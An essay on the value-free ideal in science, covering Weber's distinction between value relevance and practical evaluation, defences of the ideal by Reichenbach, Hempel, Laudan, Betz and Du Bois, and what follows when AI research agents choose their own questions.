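# Why value-free science still lets values choose its questions, and what follows when AI chooses them

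## The value-free ideal and the stages of research

The value-free ideal is the view that scientists should keep their moral, social and political values out of gathering evidence and accepting claims. On this view, a toxicologist who hopes that a chemical is harmless may not treat that hope as a reason to conclude that it is. Philosophers gave the ideal its present form in the 1950s and 1960s, though its roots go back centuries. Most specialists now reject it. In *For Values in Science* (2024), Matthew Brown describes a near consensus against it but notes that new defences still appear fairly regularly.

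Nearly all defenders and critics of the ideal accept that values may help decide what scientists study. Hugh Lacey, a philosopher who wants to keep social values out of judging theories, has criticised the social values behind the choice of agricultural research projects. Heather Douglas, whose attack on the ideal set off much of the recent debate, thinks it proper for a scientist to take up a project because she cares about the subject. Douglas writes in *Values in Science* (2016) that philosophers of science never contested this influence of values on what scientists explore.

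The agreement is puzzling for both defenders and critics of the value-free ideal. Scientists can only weigh evidence that somebody has collected, and what people collect depends on what they ask. So a defender who fears that values will corrupt the answer needs to explain why they are harmless in choosing the question. A critic who accepts a role for values throughout research must instead explain what, if anything, is special about that choice.

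The puzzle now matters in practice because research agents, which are AI systems that carry out research over many steps, sometimes choose their own questions. Anyone who builds or uses such a system has to decide whose values should guide the choice, or show that the system can choose well without any values.

### Where values can enter

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* lists four stages at which values can affect research, taken from a 1917 essay by the German sociologist Max Weber: choosing a problem, gathering evidence on it, accepting or rejecting a hypothesis in light of that evidence, and publishing the result, which other people then apply. According to the article, most philosophers of science see little to argue about in the choice of a problem or the application of a result. The dispute is over gathering evidence and accepting claims. In *An Introduction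 to Values and Science*, Kevin Elliott and Ted Richards illustrate the role of values in application with a nuclear power plant. Scientists can estimate how likely it is to malfunction, but whether to accept that risk depends on what people want.

Most later writers use a formulation of the ideal from Douglas's 2009 book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*. As Elliott quotes it in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, the value judgments "internal to science", meaning those that scientists make in evaluating and accepting results, are to be "as free as humanly possible of all social and ethical values". The ideal therefore does not apply to choosing a topic or putting results to use, which are external in this sense. Douglas's wording does not mention gathering evidence either. Other formulations do, including the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but even these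 cover only the two middle stages. They also allow ethical limits on how evidence is gathered, since defenders of the ideal agree that scientists must protect the people they experiment on.

The value-free ideal is a claim about what scientists ought to do. Evidence that scientists let their politics influence their findings does not refute it, any more than widespread lying refutes the duty to be honest. Whether scientists could in principle keep such values out of their findings is a separate question.

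The ideal also allows scientists to use epistemic values, qualities such as simplicity and accuracy that count toward accepting a theory as knowledge. (Some authors call these values "cognitive" or "constitutive".) Suppose that an agronomist plots crop yield against the amount of fertiliser. A straight line passes near all the points, and a more complicated, wavy curve fits them almost exactly. She must judge how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, and the ideal permits that judgment. But she may not pick the line because it makes her sponsor's fertiliser look effective, or because she wants farmers to use less of it. Those reasons rest on profit and conservation, which are contextual values, meaning values that people bring to science from outside. Because the ideal bars only non-epistemic values, Douglas finds "value-free" a somewhat inaccurate label for it. Several critics, including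 Helen Longino, doubt that anyone can cleanly separate the two kinds of value.

### The parts of agenda choice

Choosing a problem involves at least four decisions: which area to work in, which specific question to ask, what method to use and when to stop. Together they make up agenda choice, and every such choice leaves something else unstudied. An example from *Science Wars and Policy Wars*, the opening chapter of Douglas (2009), helps distinguish the four decisions. Suppose someone wants to know for certain whether a common water pollutant causes cancer in humans.

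Somebody must first decide to spend money on water and health rather than on, say, particle physics. Individual scientists rarely decide this alone, because governments and companies decide much of it through funding. Douglas notes that private sources paid for over half of scientific research in the 2000s. In some areas, people disagree about whether the research should be done at all. The standard example is gain-of-function research, in which virologists give dangerous viruses new abilities to study them. It might produce knowledge that helps prevent a pandemic, but it also risks starting one.

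A research area contains many specific questions. A team could ask whether the pollutant causes cancer, by what mechanism, at what dose, or how cheaply a waterworks could remove it. A team that wants a regulation passed soon and a team that wants to understand cell damage would choose different questions, though both would say they were working on the same problem.

The next stage is choosing a method, and every option has a drawback. Animal studies leave doubt about whether humans respond as the animals do. The biochemical mechanisms are often too complex to trace in full. Epidemiologists study people in their ordinary lives, where many other things could have caused the cancer. A definitive study would confine many people, give them controlled doses and wait for cancer, which usually takes a decade or more to appear. Douglas observes that such a study would be immoral, as well as expensive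 and unwieldy. Moral values therefore rule out the most informative method, and defenders of the value-free ideal do not object to this.

They do object when scientists choose a method to secure a result. Douglas retells a case from the philosopher Torsten Wilholt, in which researchers were supposedly testing whether certain synthetic substances act like oestrogen. The question was reasonable, but the researchers used a strain of mouse that is insensitive to oestrogen, which ensured a negative finding.

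The decision about when to stop is the hardest to assign to a single stage. Philip Kitcher, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that scientists go through the stages many times, and not always in order, each time deciding whether the results so far justify carrying on or whether to switch to another line of research. If a team drops the pollutant because a different chemical now looks more urgent, it has made an agenda choice and may consult its values freely. But if it stops because it considers the question answered, it has accepted a claim, and under the value-free ideal its contextual values should have had no part in that. An outsider might not see which kind of decision the team has made, and I doubt its members could always tell either.

 

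Douglas goes further, arguing that values can legitimately influence how much evidence is enough because scientists face inductive risk, the chance of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. There is therefore firm agreement that values may guide the choice of research area and specific question. That agreement extends only partly to method, and for the decision to stop, it depends on the scientists' reasons for stopping.

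### Do, must and should

People who say that values choose the questions of science may be making any of three claims.

Hardly anyone denies the factual claim that values influence the research agenda, since scientists have interests and funders have purposes. A person can accept this claim and still regret the influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that the influence may make science shallower and slow its long-run progress, though it also turns scientists toward problems that society finds urgent.

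A stronger claim is that values *must* influence the agenda. The usual argument is that scientists cannot pursue every truth, so they need some basis for choosing among them. Kitcher holds that value judgments supply that basis. His example of a truth of no interest is the total number of offside positions in a low-level football competition. Weber also thought that science could not proceed without values to pick out what is significant.

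One answer is that scientists could choose questions at random. Zina Ward examines this "randomizer reply" by first distinguishing four ways a choice can be value-laden. As Elliott and Richards summarise them, values may motivate a choice, justify it, cause it, or be affected by it. A lottery among questions would remove values as the motive for picking the winner, but the choice would still affect things people value. If the lottery picked the football statistic over the pollutant, the people who drink the water would be worse off. Someone also has to decide which questions go into the lottery, and why to hold one. Brown reports a similar argument from Joyce Havstad about scientists who might flip a coin when the evidence is uncertain. She argues that their reasons for using the coin would involve contextual values. The "must" claim therefore still holds, but in a weaker form than its supporters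 may have had in mind, since no one need have preferred the winning question.

The claim that values *should* influence the agenda is about good practice. Elliott and Richards support it with the example of a researcher who studies cancer to save lives. People rightly applaud such a researcher, so it seems appropriate and even advisable for scientists to consider values when they choose a topic. The example better supports a permission to consider values than a duty to do so, because people can applaud the cancer researcher without blaming a mathematician who studies prime numbers out of curiosity.

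Some people think society's concerns should not influence even which questions science pursues, a view philosophers call the autonomy thesis. *The Value-Free Ideal, the Autonomy Thesis, and Cognitive Diversity* treats this thesis as distinct from the value-free ideal, and it is, because a person can want society to choose the questions and still want scientists to answer them without regard to society's wishes. But a person can also hold both. In *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* (2025), Elliott suggests that the physicist Percy Bridgman and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi may have done so, since they thought scientists should choose basic research projects solely by their scientific promise. If he is right, Douglas's remark that philosophers never contested the role of values in choosing questions is true about whether values do play that role, but too strong about whether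 they should. Brown writes more carefully that many defenders of the ideal, though not all, give values a legitimate part in choosing questions.

### One ideal or several

Elliott sees the stricter view of Bridgman and Polanyi as one of many signs that the value-free ideal is a family of ideals. He examines the terms "values", "freedom" and "ideal" in turn and finds three open questions about each.

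People can disagree about which kinds of values to exclude (it is unclear whether a taste for elegant theories is epistemic), what a value is, and whose values matter. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann appear to read the ideal as a ban on scientists' own personal values. A scientist who settled a hard choice by using the values of the people it affects would comply with the ideal on their reading but violate it on Douglas's.

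The word "freedom" leaves open which activities should be free of values, which of Ward's four senses of "value-laden" is meant, and which attitudes toward a claim the ideal governs. Tarun Menon and Jacob Stegenga confine the ideal to drawing inferences. Lacey excludes social values from the judgment that a theory is established but allows them a role when scientists adopt a theory to guide their research, so whether he counts as a defender of the ideal depends on the version. Even Douglas keeps a narrow version, since she denies that values may affect how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis.

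The remaining questions are how far the value-free ideal also describes science at its best, whether it is a state to reach, a pursuit or a working guideline, and when it holds. Menon and Stegenga, for instance, grant that scientists cannot and should not reach complete freedom from values, but think trying is still worthwhile.

Brown is not persuaded that this creates several ideals. He sees variations on one core definition, and he thinks social and ethical values either have a role in the internal phases of scientific reasoning or they do not. Elliott replies to this kind of objection that nobody has shown where the internal phases begin. He lists choices of method, concepts, study design, data and models that come between choosing a research question and communicating the outcome, and he sees no clear dividing line among them.

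Brown's definition is enough for deciding whether someone accepts the ideal as philosophers usually state it. Elliott's list matters more for agenda choice, because method and stopping point fall where the boundary is unclear. Elliott also warns that because the usual definition allows values to influence the choice of questions, philosophers may dismiss that influence as trivial, even though the details of a research question can profoundly shape what scientists learn.

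## Weber: values select the question but not the answer

Max Weber (1864–1920) gave the best-known early argument that scientists need values to choose their questions but may not use them to settle the answers. He was thinking of the social sciences. Many German economists of his day wanted their subject to be an "ethical science" that could show governments what was right, and Weber denied that any empirical science could do so. He set out his position in *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* (1904), written to explain the editorial line of the *Archiv für Sozialwissenschaft und Sozialpolitik* when he and two colleagues took over the journal. He returned to the subject in *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics* (1917), the essay on which the four stages of research described above are based. In *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture to students that Tribe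 (2018) dates to the same year, he applied part of the argument to natural science as well.

### From an inexhaustible world to a question

Weber's argument begins with how much detail the world contains. A historian who tried to describe a single purchase completely would have to record the coins, the buyer's mood, the origin of the goods and much else, and each of these could be broken down further. The purchase's causes are also endless, because every cause has causes of its own. Weber calls an exhaustive causal account of any concrete event "simply nonsense". Every study therefore covers only a selected part of its subject.

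In his 1904 essay, Weber argued that laws cannot guide the selection, although many of his contemporaries thought that whatever recurs in events is essential and the rest is accident. Astronomers, whose science served as the model for this view, borrow their laws from mechanics and use them to explain one particular arrangement of bodies, which interests them as an individual case. A complete set of social laws would be a real help in understanding capitalism, as a textbook of organic chemistry is in understanding animals and plants, but nobody could deduce from it the things that actually exist. A historian of the modern economy wants to know why exchange now happens on a mass scale. Exchange had the same general features in antiquity, and a law that covers both periods equally well gives her no reason to ask that question.

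Facts alone do not determine which of them deserve study. Weber argues that a piece of reality becomes worth studying when it bears on something people value, a link he calls value relevance. A subject can have this relevance whether or not people approve of it. He remarks that prostitution is as much a cultural phenomenon as religion or money, since all three relate to things people care about.

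The last step in Weber's argument is that an investigator's values determine what she studies and how far she follows the causes, but do not make her result valid for some people and invalid for others. He uses a Chinese reader as his example of someone from a distant culture. Such a reader may feel nothing for the ethical ideals behind a German study, or may reject them. His interest in the result may also differ, but if the proof is correct, he must be able to accept it.

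Weber defends this step less fully than the others. He writes that scientific truth is what holds for all who seek the truth, which is closer to a definition than an argument. He also writes that investigators, whatever their viewpoint, must use their concepts according to common norms of thought. This reason is incomplete because, although the norms prevent a researcher from excusing a bad inference by appealing to her values, her values may still have shaped the concepts she uses in a good inference.

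### Value relevance and practical evaluation

By 1917 critics had objected that choosing a subject is already an evaluation, so no science can be free of values. Weber replied in *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics* by distinguishing practical evaluation from value relevance. A practical evaluation is a judgment that some state of affairs, which people could influence, is satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Value relevance means only that the matter bears on a value. An employer and a trade unionist may both find wages an urgent subject while disagreeing about whether wages should rise. Weber demanded that scientists keep their practical evaluations separate from the work of establishing facts, which is usually called value freedom. They may still find some facts more interesting than others.

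Weber did not claim to have invented value relevance. In 1904 he told readers that everything important in his essay was tied to the work of modern logicians, particularly Heinrich Rickert, a philosopher in the tradition of Kant. In 1917 he referred them to Rickert again instead of explaining value relevance himself. In *The Role of Values in the Selection and Formulation of Scientific Problems*, Esmaili and Fazlali Dastjerdi (2025) identify Weber's own contribution as what he called value interpretation, which means spelling out the different standpoints from which one subject might matter. They trace it to Nietzsche's view that people always know things from some perspective and that their highest values conflict. On this reading, Rickert showed that researchers cannot choose a problem without values, and Weber added a way to find out how many problems a single subject contains.

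Weber's 1917 essay includes an example from music history. Folk singers in many parts of the world developed polyphony, in which several melodies sound at once, but it grew into harmonic music, built on chords, only in Europe. Weber asks why, and he says openly that the question reflects the interests of modern Europeans. He answers with causes that other people can check, including new instruments, a rational system of notation and the situation of the western church. Monks in the northern mission areas reworked folk polyphony for their own purposes, while Byzantine monks left the arranging to composers trained in the Greek tradition.

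A second historian might love Byzantine chant and not care for harmony. She would ask why the eastern monasteries kept their Greek-trained arrangers and how this affected the chant. If the first historian is right about the western monks, she can accept his explanation without enjoying symphonies, and he can accept hers. They would quarrel if he wrote that the East had *failed* to develop harmony, because he would be treating a different musical aim as a botched attempt at his own. Weber warns that historians who start to evaluate may put down to a "mistake" or a "decline" what really followed from other people's ideals. The first historian's remark would then be wrong about the cause as well as rude.

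The two historians can agree despite their different values only if both accept the rules of empirical explanation, at least for the purpose at hand. Weber imagines a devout Catholic and a Freemason attending the same course on the history of religion. He asks the Catholic to grant only that an explanation of Christianity's origin without miracles, if one is possible, must take the form that science tries to give it. The Catholic can still believe that miracles occurred, and the two can still evaluate the church differently. Weber admitted in 1904 that belief in the value of scientific truth is itself a product of certain cultures, and that science has nothing to offer a person who lacks that belief.

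### Why science cannot prove its results worth knowing

Someone could accept all those rules and still doubt that science is worth doing. Weber says in the lecture that every science presupposes that its results are "worth being known", which no scientist can prove by scientific means. Medicine shows doctors how to prolong life, but not whether they should do so for a dying patient who begs them to stop. Legal scholars can say which rule would bring about a given result, but not whether there should be law at all.

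Findings state what exists and what causes what. A person can use them to work out the best means to an end and what she would have to give up for it, but she cannot infer from them that the end is worth pursuing, however many findings she has. Weber also believed that people's ultimate values are in permanent conflict and that reason cannot rank them, but the argument does not need this much stronger claim. Hammersley (2017), in *On the Role of Values in Social Research*, defends most of Weber's position but thinks he was wrong about this, unless "reason" means strict deduction from premises beyond all doubt. People can argue well or badly about which research is worth doing, even though no experiment will settle the matter.

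Some of Weber's contemporaries hoped to derive values from history. If society is plainly moving in some direction, they thought, people ought to help it along. Weber replied that even the clearest trend can only help people choose the means to an end they already have. A person who cares above all about the power of the state may favour an absolute monarchy in some circumstances and a radical democracy in others. If he switches because conditions change, his end is still the power of the state.

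Weber's harder example is the syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist. Suppose social scientists prove to him that his strikes will fail and strengthen his opponents. The proof gives him a reason to stop if he strikes in order to win, but not if he strikes to keep alive an attitude he holds sacred. In the second case, he can go on striking without being wrong about the facts. By the same reasoning, a forecast of where research is heading is not by itself a recommendation to go there.

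Facts can still inform the choice of which questions to study. Scientists can tell a funder that its goal is unattainable, or that the only way to reach it has side effects the funder would hate. Weber also thought that careful discussion of values could give empirical research new problems. For example, he argued that an anarchist could be a good teacher of law, although a leading jurist had said he would not accept one because anarchists deny that law is valid. An anarchist does not share assumptions that other lawyers take for granted, and so may notice problems in the foundations of legal theory that they miss. His politics would help him find the question, but he would have to answer it with the same methods as everyone else.

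If questions depend on values, they will change with the culture. For example, interest in the condition of industrial workers spread in Germany in the 1880s, and Weber's own journal made this one of its main subjects. As labour conditions became routine business for legislators, its contributors moved on to the wider effects of capitalism on modern culture. Weber concluded that the cultural sciences could never have a final list of problems, however much they discovered. For long periods specialists analyse their data as an end in itself and forget the values that once made the subject important to them, which Weber thought was healthy. But eventually "the light of the great cultural problems moves on", and researchers have to rebuild their concepts.

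### Whether values leak into the concepts

By Weber's own account, values still influence research after a scientist has chosen a question. He writes in *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* that the guiding point of view matters greatly in constructing the conceptual scheme, but that investigators must follow common norms when they use it. His main tool was the ideal type, a deliberately one-sided model that a researcher makes by exaggerating some features of reality and fitting them into a consistent whole. One example is a market in which every trader is perfectly rational. Weber accepted that researchers could build many different ideal types of "capitalistic culture", all from real features, because they find different features significant.

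Weber's safeguard is that researchers compare the model with the historical record. They do not treat it as a description or as a standard of goodness, and he notes that there are ideal types of brothels as well as of religions. Suppose that in a society organised purely around handicrafts, capital could accumulate only from ground rent. If a historian finds that medieval capital also came from somewhere else, she has learned that medieval society was not purely a handicraft society. Her interests led her to the model, but they did not determine the result of the comparison. Weber knew that the safeguard can fail. He complained that writers on the "essence" of Christianity slide from features that are useful for comparison to features that they themselves find valuable.

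Definitions are a harder case. Hammersley gives the example of poverty, which researchers define differently partly because of their values. Suppose that all incomes in a country double while prices stay the same. If poverty means being unable to afford a fixed basket of goods, many people will have escaped it. If it means having less than 60 per cent of the median income, nobody will have escaped it. Hammersley advises researchers to explore what each definition implies for the findings and not to promote one as the only valid choice. This keeps the results true, since the two findings are compatible once each is stated with its definition. But a headline saying that poverty has fallen can still mislead the public, because it seldom includes the definition.

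Esmaili and Fazlali Dastjerdi conclude that values also influence which data researchers collect and which causes they identify. They divide the choice of a problem into three stages: a researcher becomes interested in a subject, selects an aspect of it in light of some value, and then relates that interest to the other values that might apply. In their example of killings within families, a researcher worried about social decay would collect data on addiction and poverty, while one who cares about political stability would look at authoritarian rule or revolutionary upheaval. Others would look at religious observance or mental illness. A feminist researcher might reject the label "domestic homicide" and study femicide instead.

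These researchers could mostly accept one another's answers, because a killer's addiction and a country's political turmoil may both have contributed to a death. It would be a mistake to call one factor *the* cause, and Weber criticized people who explained all history by economics for doing this. He thought a one-sided approach was useful as a division of labour, provided that nobody mistook it for the whole explanation. Femicide raises a different problem, because the category leaves out men and boys killed at home and can include women killed by strangers, so its rate may rise while the rate of domestic homicide falls. Both figures can be correct, but neither can replace the other. Weber can therefore maintain that no value makes a false claim true, but he has more difficulty keeping values out of what the true claims are about.

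### Whether the argument covers natural science

In 1904 Weber contrasted natural scientists, who prize laws for their generality, with students of culture, who want to understand particular things and for whom the most general laws are the least informative. Hammersley follows him and presents value relevance as a requirement of social research, which describes and explains individual phenomena. Yet in the lecture Weber says that physicists, chemists and astronomers also assume, but cannot prove, that the ultimate laws of the cosmos are worth knowing.

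The two statements are consistent. Every science rests on an unprovable judgment that its kind of knowledge is worth having. In the study of culture, values also determine which individual object is studied and which of its features count. A physicist who accepts that general laws are worth knowing can rank questions by how general their answers would be, without consulting further moral or political values. This works for only part of natural science. Nobody would choose to study a particular water pollutant, out of thousands of chemicals, because the laws that govern it are general. Weber described clinical medicine as a natural science with a fixed practical value, the health of the patient.

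### Hammersley's defence and Douglas's dating

Social scientists now widely reject Weber's position, but Hammersley argues that most of them have rejected a caricature of it. Value neutrality requires that factual knowledge be the only goal of research, and that researchers try to limit any bias from their practical commitments. Weber never wanted to exclude epistemic values such as truth and objectivity, by which Hammersley means taking account of everything relevant to the task and nothing else. Value neutrality also doesn't imply that findings will help all political sides equally.

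Hammersley also thinks the alternatives are worse. Some sociologists have proposed that researchers act as advocates, much as lawyers do. He objects that if clients paid, groups without money would go unrepresented, and if the state paid, somebody would have to decide which groups deserved support. Either way, the public would have good reason to think the research biased. These are serious objections to open partisanship, but they have less force against critics who reject the value-free ideal and still do not want researchers to take sides for a client.

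Critics have complained that "neutral" social scientists put themselves at the service of governments and companies. Hammersley replies that the fault lies in adopting some value standpoints and neglecting others, not in neutrality. He may well be right, but the complaint then becomes one about how researchers choose their questions, and he concedes in a note that Weber did not deal very effectively with how they should choose among value standpoints.

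Esmaili and Fazlali Dastjerdi argue that the choice can at least be rational. They compare values to Kant's "ideas of reason", which organise experience without being derived from it. They say reason would rank a high rate of student suicide above odd fashions in beards as a research subject. But this example is easy, because hardly anyone cares more about beards. It does not help a funder choose between research on suicide and research on cancer, and Weber expected the hardest choices to be between values that both have a serious claim.

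Scholars also disagree about whether Weber held the value-free ideal. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) names him as the most famous author of an early version. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas traces the ideal to later philosophers, who responded to the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s by separating how scientists discover a claim from how they justify it. These philosophers allowed only reason and evidence in justification. On her chronology, Weber is a forerunner who did not yet hold the full ideal.

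Weber's essays give her some support. He condemned wishful thinking and complained that social scientists interpreted causes according to whether the results favoured their own ideals. His main target, though, was the scholar who presents an evaluation as a scientific finding. He did not discuss inductive risk, which became a central issue in the later debate. A toxicologist who asked for stronger evidence before declaring a chemical safe, because people would die if she were wrong, would not be presenting an evaluation as a fact, though Weber might still have said that she was mixing the two.

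## Defenders of value-free science: why a question's origin does not bear on its answer

Weber held that scientists can choose a question based on their values without affecting whether the answer is valid, but he gave little argument for why the answer's validity is unaffected. Later philosophers argued that how well evidence supports a claim depends on what the evidence is and what the claim says, not on why somebody looked for the evidence.

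### Discovery and justification

In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, which is how a thinker arrives at a claim, from the context of justification, which is how the claim relates to its evidence. He modeled the distinction on mathematics. A mathematician may find a theorem by guesswork, but she publishes a proof, and readers can check the proof without knowing how she found the theorem. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reichenbach says that people must likewise learn to separate theories about the world from "the subjective way of finding" them. On the standard interpretation, the distinction means that moral and political values may help someone think of a theory but are irrelevant to whether the evidence supports it.

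Probability theory shows what the separation requires. Suppose a team thinks it as likely as not that a water pollutant causes cancer in rats. Its test comes out positive 90 per cent of the time if the pollutant does cause cancer, and 10 per cent of the time if it does not. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, a positive result raises the probability to

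(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

A campaign group that wants the pollutant banned and a manufacturer that wants to keep selling it should both get 0.9, because the formula has no term for what they want.

The motive for a study would matter if it changed one of the numbers. In the oestrogen study, the insensitive mice would give a negative result whether or not the hypothesis was true. With the figures above, a negative result from a proper test lowers the probability of the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.1, while a negative result from the insensitive mice leaves it at 0.5. A reader who knows about the strain can get this right without asking who paid for the study, but a reader who doesn't know has good reason to ask, because the motive can be a clue to a hidden flaw in the method. The defender's claim is that the motive adds nothing once the method is fully known. In symbols, P(H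 | E, K, M) = P(H | E, K), where H is the hypothesis, E the result, K a full description of the method and M the motive.

There is also a practical reason to treat questions and answers differently. A town that pays for a study because it wants safe water is worse off if that wish leads the scientists to declare the water safe. Its concern gives it a reason to ask and, for the same reason, a need for an answer that does not depend on its concern. (A manufacturer that only wants a certificate has no such need.)

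Ernest Nagel used the argument in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*, part of his 1961 book *The Structure of Science*, against people who thought social science could not be objective because social scientists choose problems according to their values. Nagel replied that natural scientists' interests also determine what they study, and that this by itself does not prevent objective inquiry in any field. He also distinguished judgments that characterise something from judgments that appraise it. A vet who says a dog is anaemic is estimating how far its blood falls short of a standard. If she adds that anaemia is bad for the dog, she is appraising. People study anaemia because they care about health, but a vet who did not care could still diagnose it. The distinction is harder to draw with a word like "dangerous", which describes a technology and condemns it at the same time.

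Carl Hempel, who had studied under Reichenbach, instead distinguished judging how far evidence confirms a hypothesis from deciding to accept it. He thought contextual values have no bearing on the degree of confirmation but help determine how much risk of error is tolerable in accepting a hypothesis. If even the consequences of a mistake cannot alter the degree of confirmation, the motive for asking the question cannot either. Hempel's view therefore allows values to guide the choice of questions, but it keeps only the degree of confirmation free of them.

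### The context of pursuit

Choosing what to research doesn't fit well into either Reichenbach's context of discovery or his context of justification. An idea may occur to a chemist, and she tests it by comparing it with evidence. In between, she has to decide whether to spend three years on it, and she can decide this well or badly before she has much reason to think the idea is true.

The American philosopher Larry Laudan called this the context of pursuit in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He pointed out that scientists often have good reason to work on a theory they do not accept. A new theory usually explains less than its established rival because nobody has had time to develop it. If scientists worked only on theories they accepted, the new theory would never catch up. Laudan proposed that scientists should accept the research tradition that has solved the most important problems,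 but may pursue the one currently solving them fastest.

Other criteria have since joined his. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao, 2026) lists several: whether an idea is minimally plausible, whether it is interesting, whether it fits the available evidence, and whether it would unify or explain. It adds cost, quoting the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought that testing was so expensive that economy would override every other consideration. Cost shows why pursuit and acceptance need different reasons, since a low cost of testing is a good reason to test a hypothesis first but no reason to believe it. Ting and colleagues also worry that AI tools, by making some projects much cheaper, will draw astronomers toward those projects without anyone having judged them important.

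Laudan's distinction helps defenders of the value-free ideal because it explains how people can have good reasons for choosing a question without judging what the answer is. It does not show that those reasons should include moral ones. His own criterion is based on solved problems, and a physicist who wanted society to keep out of the laboratory could accept it. The criterion also compares theories that already exist, whereas a funder may be choosing between cancer research and particle physics. And since plausibility is among the criteria for pursuit, scientists have to assess evidence to decide what to pursue. Defenders can accept this as long as decisions about what to pursue do not also influence which theories scientists accept, though some critics argue that they do.

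### What the ideal forbids

Hoyningen-Huene (2023), in *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk*, bars non-scientific values from every assessment of data, hypotheses and theories, but lets them freely influence the choice of topic. Scientists choose topics out of curiosity, moral commitment, ambition, laziness or pressure from a superior, and he thinks none of this makes the choice objective or unobjective. For him, a report is objective when the reporter has added nothing that distorts the thing reported, and someone who has only picked a topic has not reported anything yet. The question of objectivity first arises with the choice of method, as in the case of the insensitive mice.

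Hoyningen-Huene regards freedom from values as a means to objectivity, so he judges each influence of values by its effect on objectivity. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They put the chance at no more than about one in three million, which would ordinarily have satisfied them, but they wanted to be surer because the whole planet was at stake. Their moral concern affected how much evidence they demanded, and Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that no scientist can avoid this kind of influence. Hoyningen-Huene does not count the physicists' concern as a threat to objectivity, because it made them more careful.

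Hoyningen-Huene does see a threat in the choice of topics, but only across many projects taken together. A report on a demonstration of 10,000 people might dwell on 100 rioters and hardly mention anyone else. Even if every sentence is true, readers will think the demonstration was violent. A discipline can mislead people in the same way. For much of the nineteenth century, historians concentrated on politicians, diplomats and military leaders, which produced a lopsided picture of the past even where each study was sound. Moral limits on experiments can have a similar effect. He cites a hospital's estimate that up to 75 per cent of the medications given to critically ill newborns have never been adequately studied.

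So he thinks the freedom to choose topics is harmless only if the choices balance out across a field. He notes that nobody is responsible for ensuring this, since no one can hold a scientific community to account. A funder who tried to restore the balance would also need values to decide which omissions mattered.

*Sisyphean science* (Menon and Stegenga 2023) offers a way to tell forbidden influences of values from permitted ones. If two researchers with the same evidence but different values disagree because one concludes that a claim is true and the other denies that the evidence establishes it, their reasoning contains a "bifurcation point", which scientists should eliminate under the value-free ideal. If they reach different conclusions because they care about different aspects of the evidence, they have asked different questions, which is allowed. For example, two economists may define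 poverty differently as long as they treat the definitions as separate concepts, but they contradict each other if both claim to have measured *the* poverty rate.

The test holds the evidence fixed, so it can miss the main influence of people who choose questions, which is on what evidence exists. If only manufacturers paid for research on pollutants, there might be no bifurcation points, as long as everyone drew the same conclusions from the studies the manufacturers wanted.

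### Democracy and trust

One reason for keeping values out of answers is that they make the answers less reliable, but some defenders also have political reasons. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) argues that in a democracy, legitimate institutions should set collective goals. It argues that experts who build their own values into their findings take some of that power for themselves, and also interfere with the autonomy of individuals who rely on those findings in everyday life.

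This explains why a parliament may order a study of a pollutant while the toxicologist may not slant the result. It is a weaker justification for other ways of choosing questions. If a few experts should not set public goals through their findings, it is not obvious that they, or the companies that fund much research, may set them by choosing what to study. Betz has to assume either that the people who choose the questions have the authority to do so, or that this power is much less dangerous than the power to slant results.

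*Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* argues that the ideal is self-defeating as a basis for political legitimacy, because reasonable scientific disagreement is possible in almost any case. Even experts who set their politics aside may give a government several defensible answers.

The American sociologist and historian W. E. B. Du Bois made democratic arguments for the ideal decades earlier, which *Du Bois' Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (Bright 2017) reconstructs from his writings. In 1898 Du Bois distinguished the mediate aim of science, guiding reform, from its immediate aim, truth. He thought society should support research because it can guide reform, but that scientists at work should aim only at truth. The reports of his sociological laboratory stated both aims. A reformer could choose the condition of Black Americans as a subject, but the researchers would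 have to publish whatever they found. Du Bois also applied this rule to his own side. He sympathised with Black historians who answered racist accounts of the Civil War and its aftermath, but he thought their work suffered from partisanship.

Du Bois thought that democracies decide well when they pool the experience of many well-informed people. A scientist who adjusts her findings because of their likely effects replaces the public's judgment with her own. He also thought the public would neither permit nor use research it suspected of serving a political scheme. Black and white Southerners alike would at first assume that any study of Black life served such a scheme, perhaps deportation to Africa.

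The argument from trust is hard to reconcile with a free choice of questions, because those Southerners would have distrusted the study because of the motive behind it. Under Reichenbach's distinction, the motive has no bearing on the strength of the evidence, but a person who cannot inspect the method can reasonably take the motive into account. A defender who relies on public trust may therefore need limits on the values behind questions as well. Du Bois went some way toward accepting such limits. On Bright's reading, he wanted scientists to be moved only by the desire for truth. Taken strictly, this would exclude a researcher who studies cancer to save lives, and that purpose would have to belong to the institution that employs her.

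Bright himself doubts some of the premises. He finds that Du Bois did not adequately support the claim that the public distrusts scientists with other motives, and that later work has undermined the claim that such scientists do worse research. Du Bois also had second thoughts. Late in life he compared himself to a builder who has to bridge a stream with untested materials, because some of the problems he studied required action before the evidence was in.

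### Whether scientists can comply

Critics reply that scientists cannot give useful advice without deciding which errors to risk, and that this decision needs values. Betz answers that this argument assumes scientists must say outright whether a substance is dangerous, when they could instead report a range of possibilities or say what follows from certain assumptions. Betz wants them to weaken their claims until they are as secure as the fact that Africa is larger than Australia.

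Betz's example is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors, which distinguishes six states of knowledge about a quantity. When knowledge is weakest, authors say only that scientists understand the process poorly. With better evidence they give the direction of a change, then an order of magnitude, a range, a probability and finally a full probability distribution. On Betz's reading, authors who cannot agree on a range should give only an order of magnitude. A published reply, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that the criticism still applies to the panel's work.

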